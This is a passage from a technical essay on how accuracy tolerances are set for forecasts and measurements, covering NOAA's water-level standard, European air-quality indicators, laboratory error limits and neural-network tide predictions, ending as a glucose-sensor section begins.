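NOAA no longer uses the 7.7 °C limit. *The Next Gen NOS Model Skill Assessment System Survey*, NOAA's questionnaire for users of its forecasts, gives the temperature limit as 3 °C, while the salinity limit is still 3.5.

The change seems to date from around 2007, when NOAA assessed its forecast system for Lake Ontario. At the one buoy with suitable data, 88.6% of the model's estimates of current surface temperature were within a limit that the agency called "proposed", and the RMSE was 1.88 °C. The limit can't have been 7.7 °C, because 11.4% of errors were outside it and, by Chebyshev's inequality, an RMSE of 1.88 °C allows at most 6% to be that large. If the errors were Gaussian, a limit of 3 °C would leave 11% outside, very close to the observed share. By the time NOAA (2018) assessed a new model of Lake Erie, 3 °C was among the agency's standard criteria. *Implementation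 of the Salish Sea and Columbia River Operational Forecast System* (Peng, Urizar and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Pacific coast as well.

Why NOAA changed the limit is less clear. Pilots probably didn't ask for more accurate drafts, because that would have tightened the salinity limit too. Shipping on the Great Lakes doesn't explain it either. The water there is fresh, so the whole density allowance could go to temperature, and the ship calculation would give a limit of about 15 °C. Perhaps NOAA had other users in mind, or wanted a limit that a bad model could fail. A forecast of 12 °C when the water is 19 °C would pass the original test, because an error that size is acceptable for calculating a ship's draft, but it is too large for almost any other use.

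The 3 °C limit is a more demanding test, but it is no longer tied to a specific consequence. Under the old limit, an error of 8 °C meant that the draft of a very large ship might be wrong by more than 7.5 cm. Readers cannot tell from the published figure what problem an error of 3.1 °C would cause.

### Twice the uncertainty of the measurement

European air-quality modellers start from the instrument instead of the user. Their forum, FAIRMODE, uses an indicator that de Meij, Cuvelier and colleagues (2025), in *A new set of indicators for model evaluation*, describe and test. For a single measurement *O* with uncertainty *U*(*O*), and a model's value *M*, the modelling quality indicator is

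$$\text{MQI} = \frac{|O - M|}{\beta\,U(O)}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

so a value of 1 means that the model is off by twice the measurement uncertainty. For a series of hourly or daily values, the RMSE replaces the single error, and the root mean square of the uncertainties replaces *U*(*O*). A model meets the quality objective if the indicator is no higher than 1 at 90% or more of the measuring stations.

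Suppose a station records an annual average of 30 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre, with an uncertainty of 3, and a model gives 22. The indicator is 8/6, or 1.33, so the model fails at that station. If the instrument were worse, with an uncertainty of 5, the indicator would be 8/10, or 0.8, and the same model would pass.

A rule like this makes sense because there is little point in rejecting a model for disagreeing with a gauge by less than the gauge's own error. A tolerance well below the measurement uncertainty can't be tested, because even a perfect model would fail. But this only sets a lower limit on a useful tolerance. If the instrument is poor, a tolerance of twice the uncertainty may still be too large for the intended use of the prediction.

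De Meij and colleagues compared eight European models, and the median of their results, with measurements from five countries in 2021. For fine particles (PM2.5), every model met FAIRMODE's annual objective in every country. Yet in Poland, where many households burn coal, the models underestimated winter levels by up to 13 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with at most 3 in summer. FAIRMODE assumes a higher measurement uncertainty for fine particles than for coarser ones, which makes the objective easier to meet. De Meij and colleagues question whether the criteria for fine particles are strict enough, and say that a model can pass without being fit for purpose.

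For nitrogen dioxide the reverse was true, and the models met the objective for hourly values but generally failed it for annual averages, with indicators above 1.5. Random measurement errors largely cancel over a year, so the annual average is more certain and the tolerance is tighter. The annual failures in this case reflect a real fault in the models, whose grid is too coarse to pick out busy roads. When the roadside stations were excluded, the models met the annual objective in France, Germany and Poland.

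FAIRMODE has since added indicators for particular failures, such as failing to reproduce the difference between winter and summer, or between a city and the surrounding countryside. A policymaker can learn much more from these than from the original pass or fail, but each is still scaled by the measurement uncertainty. The US Environmental Protection Agency instead uses fixed percentages, requiring a model's average bias to be within 15% for ozone and 30% for fine particles. Such limits don't loosen when the measurements are less certain, but de Meij and colleagues point out that they don't establish whether a model is good enough for a given application either.

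FAIRMODE's criteria matter because governments can use models to meet legal duties. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), member states assess their air every year and may use models as well as measuring stations. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, recommended that revisions to the law include a modelling quality objective. An EU decision on the use of modelling results cites Annex V of the directive, which recognises that models are less certain than fixed stations. Earlier EU rules permitted errors of 30% or 50% in annual averages, depending on the pollutant, and applied this limit at 90% of monitoring points.

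### Cholesterol and the body's own variation

Medical laboratories have argued about tolerances for decades. A doctor acts on a blood test result much as a user acts on a forecast, and the same kinds of error can mislead both. In *Analytical performance specifications two years after Milan conference*, Panteghini defines a performance specification as the quality, stated in numbers, that a test must have to meet clinical needs and improve health.

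The definition is hard to apply because few people know how much error in a test would harm patients. Laboratories often base the tolerance on biological variation instead. A person's cholesterol fluctuates from day to day even if nothing is wrong, and a measurement error that is small compared with this fluctuation will rarely mislead the doctor.

The usual calculation for total cholesterol takes two figures. Within one person, results vary around that person's average with an SD of about 6%. Between people, the averages themselves vary with an SD of about 15%. The calculation limits the laboratory's random error and its bias (constant error) separately, and then combines them:

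- The random error should have an SD of no more than half the variation within a person, or 3%. The person's results will then appear to vary by √(6² + 3²) = 6.7% instead of 6%, which adds about 12% to the natural fluctuation.
- The bias should be no more than a quarter of the combined variation within and between people, which is √(6² + 15²)/4 = 4.0%. At this limit, about 4.4% of healthy people would be above the top of the normal range instead of the intended 2.5%.

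The total allowable error is the permitted bias plus 1.65 times the permitted SD. (For Gaussian errors, 95% of values lie below 1.65 SDs above the average.)

$$\text{TE}_a = 4.0\% + 1.65 \times 3\% \approx 9\%$$

For a true cholesterol of 5 mmol/L, a 9% tolerance is 0.45 mmol/L. The result has the form of an acceptance criterion, in which at most about 5% of errors may exceed the tolerance.

One technical objection is that the formula adds two maximum values, each calculated as if the other error were absent, so a laboratory at both limits does worse than either calculation was meant to allow. A more basic objection is that the calculation doesn't consider any treatment decision. The body keeps blood sodium very steady, so the formula gives a total allowable error of about 0.7%, which laboratories struggle to meet, though it isn't obvious that an error of 1% would harm patients. For water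 levels, this method would have the same fault as R², since it would set a looser standard where the tides were larger.

In 1999, a conference in Stockholm ranked five ways of setting these limits, from the effect on patients at the top to the current state of the art at the bottom. Ten years later, as Panteghini recounts, two of its organisers saw that the scheme was hard to apply and needed simplifying. A second conference, in Milan in 2014, reduced it to three models: the effect on clinical outcomes, biological variation, and the state of the art.

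In principle, the outcome model is the medical version of the ship calculation, starting from the harm done to patients and working back to the measurement error that causes it. Horvath, Bossuyt and colleagues, in *Setting analytical performance specifications based on outcome studies*, ask whether this can be done. A direct trial would have to give some patients less accurate results and follow what happened to them, which is slow, expensive and ethically awkward. It is easier to calculate how many patients a given error would move across a treatment threshold, or to ask clinicians which errors would change what they do, as the designers of the error zones for glucose meters did. Either way, the resulting tolerance holds only for one use of the test. A cholesterol error of 9% can turn a true 4.6 into a measured 5.0, which matters if a doctor treats at 5.0 but hardly matters if the threshold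 is 7.

### The cost of acting and the cost of not acting

Where people can put a price on a wrong decision, they can calculate how much risk to accept. Suppose that a captain can wait for a higher tide, at a cost *C* of 20,000 dollars. If the ship sails and the water is too low, it gets stuck behind other traffic and the delay costs a loss *L* of 100,000 dollars. If *p* is the chance that the water will be too low, sailing has an expected cost of *pL*. Waiting costs *C* regardless, so the captain should wait when

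$$p > \frac{C}{L} = \frac{20{,}000}{100{,}000} = 20\%$$

Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. For a tanker that could run aground at a loss of 2 million dollars, the threshold falls to 1%.

To convert the threshold to centimetres, the captain needs to know how the forecast's errors are distributed. Predictors A and B from the previous section have the same RMSE. Suppose that B's rare 50 cm errors are all dangerous ones, where the forecast is too high. The table gives the spare water that the forecast must show before it is worth sailing.

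| Highest acceptable risk | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (delay) | 7.6 cm | 2.8 cm |
| 1% (grounding) | 21 cm | 50 cm |

So B is the better forecast for the captain who risks a delay, and much the worse one for the captain of the tanker.

The calculation can also start from the margin and give the accuracy the predictor needs. If a port wants tankers to sail whenever the forecast shows 15 cm to spare, then no more than 1% of forecasts may be over 15 cm too high. For a predictor with Gaussian errors, this would require an SD of at most 6.4 cm. The tolerance comes from the physical margin and the allowed share from the cost-loss ratio. Without that ratio, the share tends to be a round number that nobody justifies. The 1% limit also has to hold on the days when captains face the decision. Forecasts that are over 15 cm too high 1% of the time across the year might be that far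 off 10% of the time when a cold front is coming.

Medical statisticians use the same reasoning to judge yes-or-no predictors, in a method called decision curve analysis. They calculate a net benefit, which counts the correct warnings and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how much a false alarm matters. With TP for true positives (correct warnings), FP for false positives (false alarms), *n* for the number of cases and *p*ₜ for the threshold *C*/*L*:

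$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Imagine 1,000 planned sailings, 100 of which would meet water that was too low. A forecast gives a warning for 200 of them and is right about 80. For the captains who risk only a delay, the threshold is 20%, so a false alarm counts for 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of a correct warning:

$$\frac{80}{1000} - \frac{120}{1000} \times 0.25 = 0.05$$

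Always sailing has a net benefit of zero, and always waiting has a net benefit of −0.125. Using the forecast is better than either, and it saves 4,000 dollars per sailing compared with always sailing.

For the tankers, whose threshold is 1%, a missed warning matters far more than a false alarm. The forecast misses 20 of the 100 dangerous sailings, and its net benefit is 0.079, compared with 0.091 for always waiting, so the tankers would do better to wait every time. A forecast that gave probabilities could warn them at a lower predicted risk, which is why statisticians plot net benefit across a range of thresholds. A sensible acceptance criterion would require a predictor to beat both "always act" and "never act" at every threshold its users have.

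The loss from a grounding is harder to estimate than the 20,000 dollars for waiting because it could include an oil spill or a death, and small changes in the estimate move the threshold a long way. The simple rule also assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. The person who makes the decision often bears only part of the cost. A shipping company pays for the delay, but a town along the channel may pay for much of the spill, so a threshold based on the company's costs alone would be too high for the town.

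### Limits set by what current methods achieve

All the methods described so far can produce a limit that no existing predictor meets. The alternative is to require roughly the accuracy that good predictors already achieve. Laboratories call this the state of the art, and it was one of the three models accepted at Milan.

Haeckel, Wosniok and Streichert (2015), in *Optimizing the use of the "state-of-the-art" performance criteria*, defend basing tolerances on the state of the art. They argue that outcome studies are difficult to carry out and that most other approaches rest to some degree on experts' subjective opinions, whereas biological variation and the state of the art are more objective. Anyone can indeed measure how accurate today's laboratories are, but that doesn't show how accurate they need to be. If a regulator sets the limit at the error that four out of five laboratories achieve,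 four out of five will pass, whether or not their results are useful to patients.

Westgard, in *Setting specifications for setting specifications for*, is scathing about the Milan scheme, which he says mostly merged three of the Stockholm levels into the lowest one, the state of the art. But he credits the conference with a real advance in recognising that some tests will never have a limit based on the best model. That seems fair, because when a test has no known link between error and harm, a limit based on current practice at least keeps out laboratories that are much worse than the rest.

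A limit based on need may be loosened when the models can't meet it. The NOS standard of 2003 allowed an error of half an hour in the time of high or low water, to help ships choose when to arrive and leave. Hess and colleagues applied the same limit to lakes, reasoning that the navigational considerations were the same. In 2007, NOAA found that its forecasts for Lake Erie failed on the timing of extreme high and low water at every gauge. By 2018, it listed the timing limit for the lake as an hour and a half. The limit seems to have been loosened because the models couldn't meet it, though there may have been a good reason, since ships don't plan around wind-driven surges on a lake as they do around tides. A captain who needed half-hour accuracy in 2003 would be no better off with the new limit.

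Keeping an unattainable limit also has drawbacks, because once everyone expects a limit to be waived, it soon stops influencing anybody. Peng and colleagues report that between 50.1% and 89.8% of water-level errors were within 15 cm, depending on the station, so none of the stations they tested met the required 90%. The system went into operation anyway. It replaced a system whose developers no longer supported it, and it was more accurate than that system at short range in parts of the Columbia River.

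This was arguably still better than widening the tolerance. Because the tolerance stayed at 15 cm, a pilot at the worst station can see that about half the errors exceed the margin the standard was meant to protect. A 30 cm tolerance would have made the same forecast look much better and left the pilot less informed. The capability of current models can justify releasing an imperfect forecast, but not changing the tolerance.

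Hess and colleagues came close to this position on one point. They accepted that forecasts would generally be less accurate than estimates of current conditions, but set the same limits for both and left the question of relaxing them to further research.

### One forecast and several tolerances

A port's water-level forecast usually has more than one kind of user. A forecast that is too high endangers a loaded ship, while one that is too low endangers a town behind a sea wall, so a limit on errors in one direction protects only one of them. The worst conditions also differ: for the ship, a cold front that pushes water out of the bay, and for the town, a storm that pushes water in. A year of test data may contain several cold fronts and no serious flood.

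Hess and colleagues recognised that tracking oil spills, following algal blooms and predicting floods would each need their own accuracy requirements, and that someone would have to work these out before choosing how to test the models. Much of that work remains to be done. NOAA describes its current thresholds as focused on navigation and has none for flooding or ice. Peng and colleagues expect their system to support ecological modelling and fishery studies, for which a salinity error of 3.5 might be far too large.

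The simplest solution is to apply the strictest tolerance to everyone. The NOS standard did this for ships by basing its density limit on the largest draft, although a ship with a draft of 10 m could accept an error of 0.75% instead of 0.5%. This works if the users' needs are similar, but with users as different as tankers and fish farms, it would withhold a forecast from some people who could safely use it.

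Accepting the forecast separately for each use avoids this, but it requires running more tests and maintaining more criteria. It also relies on people knowing which uses a forecast has been accepted for. Kayakers and builders, as well as pilots, will see a water-level forecast on a public website, and few of them will look up the acceptance report.

The remaining option is to let users apply their own tolerances, as with probabilistic forecasts. Hess and colleagues suggested drawing error bars around each forecast, wide enough to contain, for example, 90% of the errors in past tests at the same number of hours ahead. The bars could depend on the weather, such as whether the wind was from the north or the south. A 90% bar would be of little help to the tanker captain with a 1% threshold, who needs to know about the errors outside it.

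## Coastal water levels: a complete acceptance standard and the neural networks measured against it

The rest of the NOS standard gives some protection to the tanker captain who needs to know about errors outside a 90% error bar. Hess and colleagues limit how often large water-level errors may occur in each direction and how long they may last, and a forecast has to meet every limit separately at each gauge. The table converts the frequency limits from shares to hours in a year of hourly forecasts.

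| Type of error | Most allowed | Hours in a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 cm in either direction | 10% | 876 |
| More than 30 cm too high | 1% | about 87 |
| More than 30 cm too low | 1% | about 87 |
| Unbroken run beyond 30 cm on one side | 24 hours | |
| More than 30 cm, on the wrong side of the tide table | 0.5% | about 44 |

### What each limit catches

The 15 cm limit rules out a forecast whose errors exceed 15 cm too often, even if only slightly. Predictor A, the invented forecast with Gaussian errors and an SD of 9 cm, just passes, with 90.4% of its errors within the limit. Predictor B has 97.1% within the limit but fails the standard because 2.9% of its forecasts are 50 cm too low, nearly three times the share allowed.

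Counting high and low errors separately matters because they endanger different people. With a single 2% limit for both, all 175 hours of error allowed in a year could be of the kind that puts ships aground.

The 24-hour limit catches failures that are rare but long. Thirty straight hours of forecasts more than 30 cm too high make up only 0.3% of the year, but a ship that waits for the next forecast will probably get another bad one. Hess and colleagues chose 24 hours because it is the length of a typical forecast cycle. The rule has a small loophole because a single reading back inside 30 cm ends a run. A forecast could be badly wrong for 23 hours, acceptable for six minutes and badly wrong for another 23 hours, and still pass.

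The limit on worst cases concerns forecasts that are worse than no forecast. Suppose the tide table gives 50 cm, the model forecasts 70 cm and the actual level is 35 cm. The model is 35 cm too high, while the tide table is only 15 cm too high. The model predicted that the weather would raise the water, but the weather lowered it.

This definition leaves out some cases where the tide table would also have been better. If the tide table gives 50 cm, the model forecasts 0 cm, and the water is at 40 cm, the model's error is four times the tide table's. But the case doesn't count, because the model correctly forecast a level below the tide table's.

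A forecast can meet all these limits and still fail when ships need it most. It could be accurate all year except during four cold fronts, when it is more than 30 cm too high for 21 hours each time. Those errors total 84 hours, just under the 1% limit, and no run reaches 24 hours. If the forecast predicted at least some fall in the water level, none of the 84 hours would count as a worst case. A Texas winter can easily bring four strong fronts, so the forecast could pass despite failing in every one. The 84 hours also come from only four separate failures, so the true rate is hard to estimate from one year of data.

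Hess and colleagues suggested that future work assess forecasts separately during large events such as storm surges. They already wanted some analysis of large departures from the average level for lakes, but set no equivalent requirement for tidal harbours. For lakes, they also mention a scheme by two NOAA researchers that classed each forecast of an extreme event as a success, a failure or a false alarm.

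### Why RMSE has no target

Developers have to report the RMSE and the SD of the errors, but neither has a target. Hess and colleagues explain that this is because they didn't expect errors to be Gaussian and because users without a technical background find the share of errors within 15 cm easier to understand.

The first reason also explains why the standard needs its 1% limits on errors beyond 30 cm. If errors were Gaussian and averaged zero, a forecast with exactly 90% of them within 15 cm would have an SD of about 9 cm, like predictor A. It would then easily meet the 1% limits too, so checking them would be unnecessary.

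NOAA's own staff have since treated the RMSE as if the standard set a target for it. When Peng and colleagues assessed the new system for the Salish Sea and Columbia River, they described RMSEs near or below 15 cm as meeting the accepted criterion. This is a much easier test than requiring 90% of water levels to be within tolerance, as the standard does. With Gaussian errors, an RMSE of 15 cm would leave only 68% of forecasts within 15 cm. The easier test helps explain why their summary described the standard as met or nearly met, although no station met the 90% requirement.

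### Five test runs and a year of data

The standard asks for up to five kinds of run, each adding a source of error that the one before it left out.

| Run | What goes into the model | Error it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tide only | Predicted tides, no weather | Mistakes in the tide itself |
| Hindcast | Past measurements, with gaps filled | Mistakes in the response to wind and rivers |
| Test forecast (optional) | Archived forecasts, with gaps filled | Mistakes in the weather forecast |
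| Live nowcast | Recent measurements, some missing | Faults in the incoming data |
| Live forecast | Current forecasts from other models, some missing | All of these together |

A developer can use the sequence to find where a model goes wrong. If the hindcast is good and the live forecast is poor, the fault is probably in the weather forecast or the incoming data.

Hess and colleagues prefer each test to run for 365 days, but accept 180 in their summary of the requirements. Peng and colleagues planned to use a full year from July 2023. During the winter they discovered that the model's Columbia River flow data came from above Bonneville Dam and didn't match the flow downstream. They corrected the error and tested the model from mid-February to mid-August 2024. Discarding the bad months was reasonable, but the test then covered no autumn and little winter on a coast they call the "Graveyard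 of the Pacific".

### Beating the tide table, and the waiver

The standard also requires a model to do better than both the tide table and persistence, which is the tide table shifted by its recent error. Hess and colleagues apply this to each measure in turn. For the share of errors within 15 cm, the condition is

$$\text{tide table} < \text{persistence} < \text{model}$$

and for the large errors, their durations and the worst cases, the order is reversed.

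This condition is stricter than requiring a model to beat the tide table on average. A model that improved most forecasts but made more large errors than the tide table would fail. Taken literally, the condition is unworkable in some cases. If the tide table never misses by more than 30 cm in a sheltered harbour, no model can have fewer such errors. The condition also requires persistence to beat the tide table, which does not depend on the model. The review team presumably uses judgment when applying it.

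The same team can waive a target, provided the model meets most of the others. It may matter which hours and stations a waiver covers. At Vancouver, Washington, on the Columbia River, the new system's RMSE rose from 11 cm at the start of the forecast to 24 cm at 72 hours. By then, 11.0% of forecasts were more than 30 cm too high and 9.5% were more than 30 cm too low, against an allowance of 1% each. The longest run of high errors lasted 90 hours, and the longest run of low errors was even longer. Peng and colleagues suspect that the river-flow forecasts used as input to the model are the cause.

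The system provides guidance up to 72 hours ahead, but the 2003 standard lists targets only for forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, so it does not clearly cover a forecast for the third day. The standard does allow the review team to release only the shorter forecasts for a particular station, which would have suited Vancouver well.

### Neural networks at four Texas gauges

The standard covers statistical models, so anyone can apply it to a neural network that predicts water levels at a tide gauge. *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Short-Term Tide Gauge Water Level Predictions* (Vicens-Miquel, Tissot and Medrano, 2024) does this at four places on the Texas coast. North Jetty is at the entrance to the Houston ship channel and Bob Hall Pier is on the open coast near Corpus Christi. Port Isabel and Rockport are further inland, where the water usually moves less.

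The networks predicted only the surge, which is the difference between the water level and the tide table's prediction. Their inputs were recent surges and the wind along and across the shore. The team then added the tide back to get the water level, so the networks did not have to learn the tide, which the tables already predict well.

They compared five designs. The simplest, a multilayer perceptron with just two units in its hidden layer, takes all the inputs at once. Another, Seq2Seq, condenses the recent record into a short internal summary and then generates the forecast from that. The other three (the transformer, conformer and informer) use a mechanism called attention to weigh different moments in the record against each other.

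Each gauge had five years of data, and each year served once as the test year while the other four supplied the training and validation data. Because training starts from random numbers, the team trained every network five times and used the run with the median result. The table shows the share of Seq2Seq's forecasts within 15 cm, for the median of the five test years.

| Hours ahead | North Jetty | Bob Hall Pier | Port Isabel | Rockport |
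|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 95.4% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 24 | 92.4% | 94.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 48 | 89.0% | 90.6% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 72 | 87.2% | 90.1% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| 96 | 85.4% | 88.6% | 92.2% | 90.4% |
| Tide table, for comparison | 71.8% | 82.1% | 83.5% | 88.2% |

The tide table fell short of the 90% target everywhere, even after the team corrected it for rising sea level. At North Jetty, Seq2Seq reduced the share of day-ahead errors beyond 15 cm from 28.2% to 7.6%, a large improvement for ships bound for Houston. At 48 hours, when a shipper might still be deciding how much cargo to load, Seq2Seq narrowly missed the 90% target.

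For Port Isabel and Rockport, the team also tried 108 hours. The median results were 91.9% and 90.2%. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures for 108 hours, but they are the 96-hour results.)

### The median year and the worst year

A median above 90% means that at least three of the five years passed, but a port that installs the forecast will also have to rely on it in years like the other two. The year-by-year results give much shorter lead times if every year has to pass.

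| Gauge | Longest lead time, median year at least 90% | Longest lead time, every year at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Hall Pier | 72 h | 24 h |
| Port Isabel | 108 h | 48 h |
| Rockport | 108 h | 48 h |
| North Jetty | 24 h | 12 h |

The worst year at three of the gauges was 2010. At Port Isabel, the share of 108-hour forecasts within 15 cm fell to 83.6%, compared with 91% to 93% in the other four years. The Pacific swung from a strong El Niño to a strong La Niña that year, and in July a large eddy from the Gulf's Loop Current hit the Texas coast. According to Vicens-Miquel and colleagues, such an eddy typically raises the average water level by about 15 cm, which alone would use up the whole tolerance. No training year had a change of that size.

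North Jetty had no 2010 data, and its worst year was 2016, when only 77.5% of the 96-hour forecasts were within tolerance. The single year of testing specified in the NOS standard covers all the seasons but could easily miss a year like these. If the Port Isabel test had used only 2011, the result at 108 hours would have been 92.6%, which would not have revealed the problem.

### How the choice of measure changed the ranking

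Seq2Seq had the highest or joint-highest share of predictions within 15 cm in 16 of the 20 combinations of gauge and lead time. Vicens-Miquel and colleagues say that MAE or RMSE would have ranked the networks differently, with no design consistently best. They preferred the share within 15 cm because the standard requires it for operational use.

The differences between designs were small. At Bob Hall Pier, Seq2Seq beat the next-best design by an average of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, depending on the lead time. The gap between an ordinary year and a bad one was many times larger, so the choice of design probably matters less to a port than how accurate the forecast is in the bad years.

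These two considerations can also favour different networks. For 96-hour forecasts at North Jetty, the two-unit perceptron scored highest of the five designs in 2013 and 2014. In 2016, when water levels were unusual, it scored lowest, with 74.4% of its forecasts within 15 cm against 78.8% for the conformer. Someone choosing by the number of years won might well pick the perceptron despite its 2016 result.

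### What the Texas test left out

Vicens-Miquel and colleagues say that their choice of measure emphasises rare, high-impact events. That seems doubtful, because the measure counts an error of 16 cm the same as an error of a metre. The study reports no results for the 30 cm limits, the 24-hour limit or the worst-case limit, which are the parts of the standard that deal with such events. It also leaves out the height and time of high water. The team published its data and code, so the missing figures should be easy to calculate.

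Those figures could well be worse. In the plots of 96-hour forecasts, most of the errors beyond 15 cm came in runs of several hours during sharp changes in the water level. Some followed strong southerly winds, which raise the water, and others came with cold fronts, which lower it. Houston's pilots reduce the permitted draft during cold fronts, so a forecast that tends to miss them is weakest when shippers most need it.

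The wind data is a more serious problem for the longer lead times. A real 96-hour forecast has to rely on forecast wind, but the study gave the networks the measured wind for every hour up to the time they were predicting. This technique is called perfect prognosis, and it makes the test a hindcast in the terms of the NOS standard. It is a fair way to compare designs, because they all receive measured wind. But as the lead time grows, the networks depend more on the wind and wind forecasts get worse, so the 96-hour and 108-hour figures are probably the most optimistic in the study.

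The only baseline was the tide table. Persistence would have been harder to beat, especially in 2010. If an eddy has held the water 15 cm above the tide table for a week, persistence adds those 15 cm to the next forecast without any training. It might have come close to the networks that summer, or even beaten them.

The study shows that the networks met one of the standard's limits at several gauges, under better conditions than a working forecast would have. But their results at 12 and 24 hours were so much better than the tide table's that imperfect wind forecasts are unlikely to erase the advantage. The university group has put its models into operation on its website, where live forecasts can show whether the advantage holds.

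### Leaving out hurricanes

Vicens-Miquel and colleagues say that nobody should use their models during a hurricane. A network learns from past examples, and hurricanes rarely reach any single gauge. To train for them, the network would need records of several hurricanes with different strengths, sizes and paths, or realistic simulations of them. The team doesn't regard this as a limitation, because people evacuate the coast and take the strictest precautions before a hurricane arrives anyway.

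This argument is reasonable for ships. No pilot will bring a tanker up the channel during a hurricane, so forecast accuracy in those hours hardly matters for clearance under the keel. The argument is weaker for the study's other intended users, such as emergency managers, who have to decide on precautions before the storm arrives and need to know, among other things, how high the water will be.

The exclusion applies to how people should use the models, and the team kept storms in the test data. The test at Bob Hall Pier included 2008, when Hurricanes Dolly and Ike both struck Texas. The 96-hour forecasts went outside the tolerance for several hours in each storm. Keeping the storms was the honest choice, because developers who could delete them would be tempted to delete every other day with poor forecasts.

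The data may also leave out some storms because the team, to avoid long gaps, used only years in which less than 2% of the readings were missing. This rule tends to exclude the years with the worst weather, because storms can disable the gauges. Hurricane Harvey disabled the Rockport gauge in 2017, and Hurricane Hanna destroyed Bob Hall Pier in 2020.

*StormNet* (2026) describes a network that corrects a physical model's surge forecasts at 16 gauges on the US Gulf Coast. It was trained on pooled data from those gauges for 11 past hurricanes. The test was very small, covering only Hurricane Idalia in 2023. For forecasts up to 72 hours ahead, the median RMSE levelled off at 0.9 metres, an improvement of more than 50% on the uncorrected forecast. That is useful for flood planning, but the remaining error is six times the tolerance that pilots need.

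### TidalMark and average improvement

A benchmark called TidalMark shows how little an improvement factor can tell a port. Raicu, Grzenda and colleagues (2025), in *TidalMark*, collected 127 million readings from 217 NOAA gauges, but their results are for one, at Nawiliwili in Hawaii. They found that their networks were 4.7 times as good as NOAA's tide predictions one day ahead and 2.1 times as good seven days ahead. (The conclusion of the same poster gives 5.4.)

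We can't tell from either number whether a ship could use the forecast. If the tide table's average error were 50 cm, a forecast 2.1 times better would still be off by 24 cm on average. If the tide table's average error were 5 cm, the table might already be good enough. Raicu and colleagues don't report the share of errors within 15 cm or any other tolerance.

Two of the networks have the same MAE, 0.0400, and the same average squared error, 0.0028. If these are in metres and square metres, as the poster's plot of errors suggests, the RMSE is 5.3 cm. By Chebyshev's inequality, no more than about 12% of errors can then be 15 cm or larger, and the true share is probably far smaller. Both networks may well meet the 90% target at this gauge, and the benchmark would be more informative if it reported whether they do.

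The two networks' average errors match to four decimal places, but their largest errors were 26 cm and 34 cm, so only the first stayed within the standard's 30 cm limit throughout the test. A single error of 34 cm would still be well within the 1% allowance, but a ranking by MAE would not have shown that the second network might fail the standard.

Raicu and colleagues wanted to improve on the tide table during unusual weather, and they cite as an example a 2024 storm that NOAA's forecasts badly underestimated. However, their main networks receive only past water levels, not wind or air pressure. When the water has been running high, such a network can predict that it will stay high, which is roughly what persistence does, but it can't predict a storm several days ahead. The paper compares the networks only with the tide table. A comparison with persistence would have shown how much the training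 added.

*Towards LSTM-Driven Forecasts for Next-Gen Water Level Monitoring*, an accompanying report by Raicu, Grzenda and Chard, describes attempts to give the networks more information. Adding water levels from a neighbouring gauge raised the largest error from 0.24 to 0.45, and adding NOAA's tide predictions raised it to 0.60. The report attributes this to overfitting, where a network learns accidental details of its training data, especially when the networks had not been retuned for the new inputs. None of the added inputs described the weather, so it remains unclear whether wind data would help.

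### NOAA's standard and its own learned models

NOAA has not replaced the 2003 limits for water levels. Its recent survey of forecast users still lists a limit of 15 cm, with at least 90% of errors within it and at most 1% beyond 30 cm. Peng and colleagues also kept the 24-hour limit on long runs, but their list of statistics and targets omits the worst-case limit. If NOAA has dropped it, that is a pity, because it was the only limit that checked individual forecasts against the tide table.

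The software for checking the limits is changing faster than the limits are. NOAA's notes from a 2026 session on operational modelling describe a replacement for its old assessment programs, with a prototype due by the end of the year. The replacement will compare whole maps as well as single gauges, and will also cover ice.

NOAA doesn't appear to have accepted a learned water-level model under the standard yet. Urízar and Atkins (May 2026), in *NOAA's National Ocean Service*, described the agency's AI coastal model as a prototype with preliminary results. Staff were still documenting what it would take to run an experimental AI model on NOAA's computers. The agency's requirements are also written for models that calculate the movement of water from physics. Houttuijn Bloemendaal (2025), in *Observations in National Ocean Service Operational Modeling*, lists two of these hydrodynamic models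 as the approved cores for NOAA's forecast systems, with a third to follow.

A learned correction may therefore reach pilots sooner than a learned model, because NOAA can add it to a system that is already running. The agency has accepted the idea of correcting forecasts for their usual errors. *Upgrade of the Surge and Tide Operational Forecast System* (Allen, 2026) set 11 August 2026 as the date for a new version of that system. The session notes list such a correction among the main improvements but do not describe it as learned.

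The learned version, NeurOCAST, is a neural network still in development. It predicts the error of a water-level forecast so that NOAA can subtract it. The developers trained it on data from 2021 to 2023 and tested it on more than three million observations from 2024. It improved the forecasts even at gauges absent from its training data. The gains were largest in routine conditions, while extreme events remained difficult. Since most of the observations come from routine days, the average improvement could be large even if the network did not improve the forecasts for the 87 worst hours at each gauge.

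## Glucose: error zones, sensor rules and learned forecasts

The NOS standard applies the same 15 cm tolerance whether the water is high or low. A single tolerance works less well for blood glucose, because the danger of an error depends on the true level. Suppose a person with diabetes gets a reading 60 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre) too high. If it shows 310 when the true level is 250, they need insulin either way, but will probably take somewhat too much. If it shows 120 when the true level is 60, the reading looks normal, so they may leave an emergency untreated or even make it worse by injecting insulin for a meal.

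Glucose levels below 70 count as low and levels above 180 as high. Severe lows can cause confusion, seizures, coma or death, according to *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026), a study of glucose forecasts. High levels mostly cause harm over years, by damaging the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

### MARD, the usual average

Researchers usually summarise a glucose sensor's accuracy by its MARD (mean absolute relative difference). It expresses each error as a percentage of the reference value and averages the percentages:

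$$\text{MARD} = \frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|p_i - r_i|}{r_i}$$

MARD measures each error as a percentage of the true glucose level, so an error of 60 mg/dL counts as 24% when the true level is 250 mg/dL and as 100% when it is 60 mg/dL. This extra weight on low levels makes MARD a better headline metric for glucose than MAE. But low levels are rare, so even large errors at those levels may barely change the average.

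The Dexcom G6, a continuous glucose monitor, shows how this happens. Its sensor sits under the skin and reports a glucose level every five minutes. The Innolitics website reproduces the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary of the G6's trials, which compared the sensor with blood measurements, mostly from a laboratory analyser. The last row below averages the others, weighted by the number of readings.

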